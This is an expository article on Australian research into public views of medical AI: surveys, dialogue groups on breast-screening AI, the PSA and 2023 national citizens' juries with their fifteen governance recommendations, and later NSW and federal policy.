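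Respondents rated accuracy as the most important feature of an AI system in every scenario, and reducing costs as the least important. They gave speed more weight when AI was used to decide how urgently someone needed care than when it was used to read a medical test, which suggests that they read the questions carefully. But only the volunteer panel answered most of the specific questions, and few respondents can have had much experience of medical AI. The survey is also more than six years old, and AI has since become part of many people's daily lives.

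### Reasons and conditions

Survey answers don't show why people chose them. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, put similar questions to small groups and then asked people to explain their answers. One participant had chosen "neither support nor oppose" but said "I'm at both ends", strongly against AI because it was intrusive and strongly for it because it might find a shadow on a lung. A survey would have recorded the same answer for someone who was indifferent.

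Emma Frost led the study as part of Carter's group. Carter obtained the funding, supervised the work and helped run some of the discussions. In June 2022, 47 people met on Zoom in eight dialogue groups, a form of focus group in which people respond to a scenario, give reasons for what they think should happen, and may change their minds. The groups discussed AI in general, then watched a video about an app that uses AI to assess symptoms.

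Most participants supported medical AI on certain conditions. They wanted it to fix real problems, such as the lack of doctors in rural areas; one participant lived in a town where a doctor came for three hours a week. They also wanted controls to protect patients, and hoped that AI would give people more information about their own health. They did not want it to make decisions about their care or replace conversations with their doctors. One described a surgeon who refused to operate because the hospital insisted on a cheaper part, and wondered what a machine would have done.

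People with programming experience had more specific demands, including limits on data sharing and disclosure of how accurate a system was likely to be. They worried less about themselves than about people who might believe whatever a computer told them. The study's main weakness is that 89% of the participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of Australians aged 15 to 74. The symptom app may also have steered the discussion towards chatbots and away from other uses, such as reading scans.

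Carter led two studies of AI in breast screening, a use she had written about in 2019. For *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* (2023), Carter, Carolan and colleagues held eight online dialogue groups in mid-2021 with 50 women aged 50 to 74, the age range that Australia's public programme, BreastScreen, invites for screening. Two groups were for women who had had breast cancer. Carter and Aquino led the discussions, which began with a short presentation about screening and AI.

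The women were positive about AI, and their support grew during the sessions. But they wanted it to outperform the present system before BreastScreen introduced it, and some suggested testing it for five, ten or even twenty years first. They also wanted expert humans to remain central. Some believed that experienced radiologists develop a feeling for subtle or unusual changes that a machine would miss. Carter and colleagues pointed out that machine learning systems do often perform poorly on cases unlike those in their training data.

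The researchers then asked each woman to pick, from nine statements about AI in screening, the two that women would care about most and the two they would care about least. Fewer mistakes ranked first, with 35 of the 50 women placing it among the most important. Value for money came last, with 39 placing it among the least important. Only 12 chose AI working equally well for all women as most important, and ten chose it as least important. Some of the women explained that they had voted against it because a health service should provide it anyway. Without that explanation, as in a survey, the votes would look like indifference to fairness.

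The second study, *Women's views on using artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Carter, Popic and colleagues, 2024), gave women more time and information. It involved 40 women of screening age in September and October 2022. Over six days before the discussions, they watched three short videos about AI, breast screening, and the evidence for different ways of combining the two. The women set four conditions for using AI in screening: humans should keep control, there should be strong evidence that AI performs well, women should have help getting used to it, and the service should give good reasons for introducing it. For help getting used to AI, they suggested clear information, a slow introduction in stages, and a right to opt out.

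The same paper reviewed seven earlier studies, five of them from continental Europe. In a Norwegian survey of 8,355 women, 59% preferred a radiologist working with AI, 31% preferred two radiologists, and only 0.5% preferred AI alone. Support for AI alone seemed much higher in a Swedish survey, where 839 of 2,196 women would choose a computer on its own if it was at least as good as the average doctor. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, a 2025 study of women who use BreastScreen Victoria, suggests that culture may explain some of the differences between countries. The wording of the questions and the samples may matter as much, since the Swedish question assumed that the computer performed well and only 1.3% of the women invited had replied.

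Carter's more recent papers go beyond whether women would accept AI to examine how a service should use it. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (Popic, Marinovich and colleagues, 2025), 40 women compared four possible ways of using AI in reading mammograms. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) also examined women's preferences about the introduction of AI.

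In both the survey and the discussion groups, people wanted accurate systems, did not want AI to replace clinicians, and cared little about saving money. The results seem to conflict on explanation. Many survey respondents opposed hospital AI that doctors could not explain, yet 29 of the 50 women in the 2021 groups placed being told how AI works among the things women would care about least. The results probably differ because of who receives the explanation. Several women compared AI to X-rays and internet banking, which they use without understanding them, but they expected someone in the service to be responsible for the result.

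### Why acceptance is not enough

Many Australians would accept medical AI under these conditions, but their acceptance would not make its use legitimate. The women in the 2021 groups generally trusted BreastScreen to introduce AI only when it was safe and effective, so it would be circular for BreastScreen to give their acceptance as its reason for going ahead.

People can also accept something they have misunderstood. Many of the women thought AI would replace the radiographers who take the images, when it would only help to read them. Many also expected it to allow more women to have screening, which nobody has established. Most importantly, Carter and her co-authors did not discuss overdiagnosis with the women, because screening and AI were already a lot to explain in two hours. They acknowledged this as an important limitation.

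Overdiagnosis matters a great deal for the main result, because the statement chosen by 35 women defined mistakes as false alarms and missed cancers, and an overdiagnosed cancer is neither. These women therefore asked for fewer mistakes without having considered one of the main harms of screening. A few suggested that a woman who doubted an AI result could have another screening test elsewhere, which would increase her risk of harm.

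Even well-informed acceptance would not be enough, because a system that works badly for a small group of women is unfair to them however many others are satisfied. The low priority people gave to costs is not decisive either, because a public health service that ignores costs has less to spend on other patients.

Researchers can make this problem worse. In their 2024 review, Carter and colleagues found that a substantial minority of studies of public views on medical AI gave no reason for the research, or proposed using the results to educate or even manipulate people into accepting it. They called this "a difficult position to justify". A successful advertising campaign could raise support for AI without making it safer or fairer.

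They recommended that screening services tell women when AI is in use, introduce it slowly, show that it performs very well and explain why they want it. They also recommended letting women opt out where possible. Opting out would protect women who remain unconvinced, but services would have to keep enough radiologists to read these women's mammograms without AI, and AI would save less of the radiologists' time.

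## Citizens' juries and advice on governing healthcare AI

Carter and Degeling began running community juries, also called citizens' juries, in Sydney. In each jury, a small, diverse group questions experts and then agrees on recommendations, which governments don't have to follow. Carter and her colleagues use juries to find out what policies people would consider legitimate once they knew the subject well.

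### The first juries

In her University of Wollongong profile, Carter dates her first juries with Degeling to 2015. They were almost certainly the three juries on the PSA test for prostate cancer that Degeling, Rychetnik and colleagues (2015) reported that October in *What should happen before asymptomatic men decide...*, with Carter as the last of nine authors. The juries actually met in 2014, so she seems to have given the year of publication. Degeling, Carter and Rychetnik (2016) also give 2014 as the date of their PSA juries in *All care, but whose responsibility?*

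PSA testing may help some men survive prostate cancer, but it can lead to treatment that leaves them incontinent or impotent. At the time, the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners advised GPs not to raise the test with men who had no symptoms, and to explain it fully to any man who asked. Forty people from New South Wales took part in the juries. They watched recorded evidence about the benefits and harms, questioned the experts by conference call, and deliberated for an hour without the researchers. The first jury wrote its own recommendations, while the other two voted on set options.

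All three juries disagreed with the college. They wanted GPs to raise the test with men aged 50 to 70 (by 12 votes to 3 and 10 to 2 in the two juries that voted) and favoured a cooling-off period before testing. The two voting juries disagreed about when to explain the harms of biopsy and treatment. The mixed jury voted 13 to 2 to explain them before the test. The all-male jury, many of whose members already had annual tests, voted 8 to 4 to wait until a man had a raised result.

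The jurors had heard about the test's harms and still wanted GPs to bring it up, though Degeling and colleagues acknowledged that mentioning the test may encourage men to have it. A campaigner against overdiagnosis is unlikely to have chosen this outcome, which suggests that the researchers had not steered the jurors. Degeling, Thomas and Rychetnik later made the general case for such juries in *Citizens' juries can bring public voices on overdiagnosis into policy making* (*BMJ*, 2019), arguing that discussions of overdiagnosis policy often leave the community out.

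### The 2023 national jury

ACHEEV's juries had usually involved 15 people or fewer, meeting for two or three days in one community. Carter's group ran a larger jury for The Algorithm Will See You Now, which Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) described in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* The jury considered under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

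In February 2023 the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit agency that recruits people for citizens' juries, posted invitations to 6,000 households. It chose them at random from Australia Post's database, in proportion to the population of each state and territory, and one adult from each household could apply. The researchers excluded people in clinical jobs, people directly involved in developing or implementing AI, and anyone unable to speak English in a group. Only 109 eligible people responded, or 1.8% of the households. The foundation used an algorithm to draw 31 of them at random while matching the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Two dropped out and one replacement joined, which left 30 jurors. Each received $1,015 plus travel, accommodation and meals, and the researchers lent computers to people who needed them.

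The process took 18 days, from 16 March to 2 April. For the first 15 days the jurors worked online, for at least six hours each and usually much longer. They read a booklet with four case studies, met three times on Zoom, and learned about cognitive biases and how to ask critical questions. They also watched short videos by four expert witnesses:

- Farah Magrabi, a professor of biomedical and health informatics, explained what AI is and how it works in healthcare.
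- Katy Bell, a clinical epidemiologist, covered screening, diagnosis and evidence-based medicine.
- Ian Scott, a hospital physician, presented the potential and proven benefits of healthcare AI.
- Wendy Rogers, the philosopher who had disputed Carter's definition of overdiagnosis, presented the risks and harms.

Each expert reviewed the other three experts' drafts. The jurors then sent in so many questions that the researchers and experts had trouble keeping up.

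The jury finished with three days in Sydney. The jurors questioned the experts in person, discussed benefits, harms and bias in small groups, and decided which issues needed recommendations. Groups of four to seven drafted the recommendations in their own words and brought them back to the whole jury for comments, redrafting and votes. Two jurors were too ill to travel, and a recommendation went into the report only if at least 24 of the remaining 28 supported it.

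### Fifteen recommendations

| Category | What the jury recommended |
|---|---|
| Charter and framework | 1. A charter for AI in the Australian health system<br>2. An independent decision-making body to manage it |
| Benefits and harms | 3. Continual evaluation to ensure that benefits outweigh harms |
| Fairness and bias | 4. Access to healthcare AI as a universal right of all Australians |
| Patient rights and choice | 5. A guideline on patients' rights that respects their values, culture and choices |
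| Clinical governance and training | 6. Training for health workers before they use a system<br>7. Clear directions from professional bodies<br>8. Mandatory monitoring, auditing and reporting |
| Technical standards | 9. Disclosure to the regulator of a system's purpose, efficacy, training data, flaws and limits<br>10. Performance at least equal to current standard care |
| Data | 11. Training data that represent Australia's diversity |
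| Open source software | 12. Encouragement for free and open source software |
| Evaluation | 13. Independent assessment of the research behind a system, using Australian data unless overseas data are justified<br>14. Studies that reflect real clinical practice, with transparent reporting |
| Education | 15. A fully funded community education programme |

Carter and colleagues considered the charter and the independent body the most fundamental proposal, and more ambitious than a code of conduct. The charter would have to cover underrepresented groups, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, as well as rural communities, the environment, national security and sovereignty, and human rights. The jurors wanted all stakeholder groups on the body, under a chair independent of the health system and investors. They did not say whether the charter should be law or whether the body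 could stop a hospital from using an AI system, and without such powers the body might only be able to give advice.

The jurors called access to AI a right because they worried that some groups would miss out. But patients need good care, whether or not it involves AI, so a right to AI makes most sense when combined with recommendation 10, under which regulators would approve only systems that performed at least as well as standard practice and would recheck them regularly. This requirement is weaker than that of the women in Carter's 2021 dialogue groups, who wanted AI in breast screening to do better than the present system.

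The jurors justified recommendation 10 by the need for accurate detection, so a system that found many more harmless cancers could still satisfy it. Overdiagnosis does not appear in the recommendations or in the published summary of the jurors' concerns, although Bell, who gave the evidence on screening, studies how to use early detection tests without causing harm. The jurors even counted "enabling more testing" as a possible benefit. Recommendation 3 would cover overdiagnosis only if the people evaluating a system thought to look for it.

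The jury used its most cautious wording, "encourage and consider", for open source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Its reasons were much bolder, since the jurors wanted public ownership of the technology and wanted to avoid monopolies and decisions driven by money. Open source licences alone would not achieve public ownership, and they would not necessarily make a system's results explainable.

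Thirteen of the recommendations had unanimous support. Two jurors were uneasy about recommendation 4 because they did not want to extend rights beyond Australian citizens and residents. One juror objected to making mixed datasets mandatory under recommendation 11, because a specialised dataset might work better for people from a minority group. Carter and colleagues pointed out that this juror shared the others' commitment to fairness and disagreed only about how to achieve it. The jurors could reword a proposal until nearly everyone could support it, which makes the near-unanimity less striking.

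### How far to trust the jury

The most obvious weakness is that the jurors volunteered. They matched the population fairly well on recorded characteristics. For example, 37% had a degree, compared with about 26% of Australians, a much smaller gap than in the 2022 dialogue groups. But people who give up a weekend and several evenings to discuss AI may differ from their neighbours in ways that a census does not record. Carter and colleagues accepted that some selection bias was inevitable. They argued that a jury follows a political logic, in which everyone should have an equal chance of being invited and the group should reflect the community's diversity, and is not meant to measure opinion as an epidemiologist would measure a disease.

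This defence is reasonable, but it limits what anyone can claim from the result. The paper's summary goes too far when it states that "Australians welcome clinical applications of AI" if governance is strong. Thirty people can show which conditions a diverse group will agree on after studying the subject, and why, but not how many Australians share their view.

Some reviewers doubted whether a single jury could be trusted. In *Supplementary methods and results*, Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024) replied that national juries usually meet only once, and that a limited budget forces researchers to choose between repeating the process and doing it in depth. The PSA study shows what a single jury can miss, because the disagreement about when to inform men came to light only when a second and a third jury met. A jury in Ireland offers some reassurance, as its 24 members considered healthcare AI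 in late 2024 and also called for strong regulation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025).

The loss of two jurors to illness matters less. A jury of 28 is well within the usual range of 20 to 50, and having two fewer jurors made the 24-vote rule slightly harder to meet.

A more serious concern is that Carter signed the invitation, led the facilitation, helped to analyse the jurors' notes and was the paper's first author. All four expert witnesses were also co-authors. They were academics or clinicians, and none came from a company that sells AI. The overlap may be common in the group's work, because Carter and Aquino's slides on a later project, *The National Australian Citizens' Jury on using genomics in newborn bloodspot screening*, list co-investigators and expert witnesses under a single heading.

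The team's precautions included an independently chaired reference group, with members from industry, regulation, consumer organisations and clinical practice, which discussed the question and the plan. The jurors wrote the recommendations, and the paper prints them with only minor edits. Much of the drafting took place in small groups that the lead facilitators could not follow closely, which Carter and colleagues thought gave the jurors more control.

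These measures make it unlikely that Carter dictated the conclusions, but the organisers still had a lot of influence over the agenda. In the invitation letter, they described AI's "great potential" but also warned that it often fails people who already miss out on healthcare, and that health workers tend to lose skills when it takes over a task. They also instructed the jury to consider what should be done about bias and unfair outcomes. Carter and colleagues report that fairness was one of the jury's two most frequent concerns, though this partly reflects what they had asked about.

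The jury also went beyond the evidence it had heard. The case studies and most of the discussion were about screening and diagnosis, but many of the recommendations apply to all healthcare AI. Carter, as lead facilitator, chose to support this. Her team argued that juries tend to reset the agenda they are given, but conceded that the jurors' evidence was narrower than their conclusions and that other cases might have led to other judgements. The call to train staff before they use a system also applies to software that writes clinical notes. Recommendations 9 and 10 are harder to apply broadly because they depend on developers submitting their products to a regulator, which companies that make general-purpose chatbots often don't do.

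Clair Sullivan and Keren Pointon wrote an editorial, *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), for the same issue of the *Medical Journal of Australia*. They noted that a jury leaves out people who are uncomfortable taking part, but they found it far more empowering than the usual brief consultation. They considered its high cost an investment, and argued that its value would depend on whether health services carried out the recommendations promptly and systematically, which would require continuing public input.

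### What followed

Some public input did continue. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two results of the jury. One was a 12-member consumer panel on AI, with members from across Australia and chaired by the consumer health advocate Jen Morris. The other was an invitation to Carter to join the NSW Health AI Taskforce and help it implement the jury's recommendations. The page also offers the panel's report and an introductory guide to AI for consumer and community representatives.

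The outcome of the invitation is unclear. The state health department set up the taskforce in February 2024 to guide the use of AI in public hospitals and other services. The membership list in NSW Health's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 22 May 2024, includes two consumer representatives but not Carter. She may have contributed in another way, since the taskforce also had four working groups, according to Justice Health NSW's *Neville Board appointed member of NSW Health AI Taskforce*.

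Carter has also promoted the recommendations in public. At the 2023 AI.Care conference in Melbourne, she said that "people should have a say in the policies that affect them", according to Pulse+IT's *AI.Care 2023* (2023). She told the audience that the jury's recommendations called for accountability throughout, and that the jurors had asked for high-quality evidence to guard against hype. In the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?*, published after the jury's paper, she said that Australia lagged behind other countries in governing healthcare AI and needed strategies specific to health.

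In February 2025 she joined a panel on generative AI at a summit run by two federal agencies. University of Wollongong's *UOW expert to speak at national summit on digital health* (2025) quotes her as saying that the technology was promising but its risks needed careful thought. Another panellist was Jean-Frédéric Levesque, co-chair of the NSW taskforce.

The University of Wollongong also states that the jury's recommendations informed the National Policy Roadmap on AI in Healthcare. This is plausible because Magrabi co-chaired a working group of the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, which produced the roadmap and released it at the conference where Carter spoke. The alliance is a research and industry network, so its roadmap is only advice to governments.

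### Australian policy in 2025 and 2026

Three years after the jury met, Australia had no national charter for healthcare AI. In July 2026 the alliance published a new roadmap, which Magrabi co-wrote. In *Don't Walk. Run*, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2026) found "still no co-ordinated national approach" to the safe use of AI in healthcare.

Several federal bodies share responsibility for governing healthcare AI. The Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device, including AI, and already examines training data, as the jury wanted. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care oversees standards of care. Clinicians use chatbots for clinical purposes, but neither body scrutinises them because their makers do not explicitly intend them for healthcare. Monitoring is also patchy, because each state collects its own reports of safety incidents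 and general practice has no formal system for reporting them.

The federal government has reviewed its laws, and the final report, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), covers many of the jury's subjects, including bias, consent, transparency and the evidence base. The national AI plan lists this review and another on medical device software (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). The health department has also worked with the safety commission on guidance for clinicians, according to the department's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care*. Bias and consent come up in almost every discussion of medical AI, so the overlap with the jury's concerns is not evidence of the jury's influence.

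Governments have also agreed on a national framework for checking their own use of AI. It applies to public services in general, and NSW Health's *National and state requirements* describes it as advisory.

New South Wales has gone further than this for its own health services. The taskforce developed NSW Health's *Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which came out in February 2026. The guidance for consumers in NSW Health's *Priority area 1* resembles the jury's recommendations in several places. Under this guidance, services should tell patients when AI is part of their care, check that training data represent the people they treat, watch for bias, and give patients a way to challenge how AI is used. However, NSW Health's *Developing this framework* does not list the jury among its sources. It lists the 2021 edition of the alliance's roadmap, which came out two years before the jury met.

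The state also has a body that oversees AI projects, the eHealth NSW AI Advisory Service. According to NSW Health, any decision to approve AI in the public system must follow the service's advice. This gives the service considerable power, but it is part of the health system, and the jury wanted a chair from outside that system.

Coiera and colleagues proposed a National Health AI Expert Group that would include consumers, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, industry, researchers and government agencies. The group is the closest equivalent to the jury's independent body, but it would only advise the government, and the regulators would be members.

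The roadmap also raises a difficulty with the jury's wish for patients to be free to refuse AI. A modern MRI scanner already contains many algorithms, so a patient who agrees to a scan has in effect agreed to them. Coiera and colleagues wanted services to respect a refusal where there is a real choice, but left open whether a clinic may turn away a patient who will not let software take notes.

Both the jury and the roadmap call for public education, for partly different reasons. Coiera and colleagues want a national campaign to build trust in health services and counter misinformation, as well as training to help people use AI safely. The jurors also hoped education would reduce fear, but they wanted people to know enough to report breaches of the rules and hold regulators to account.
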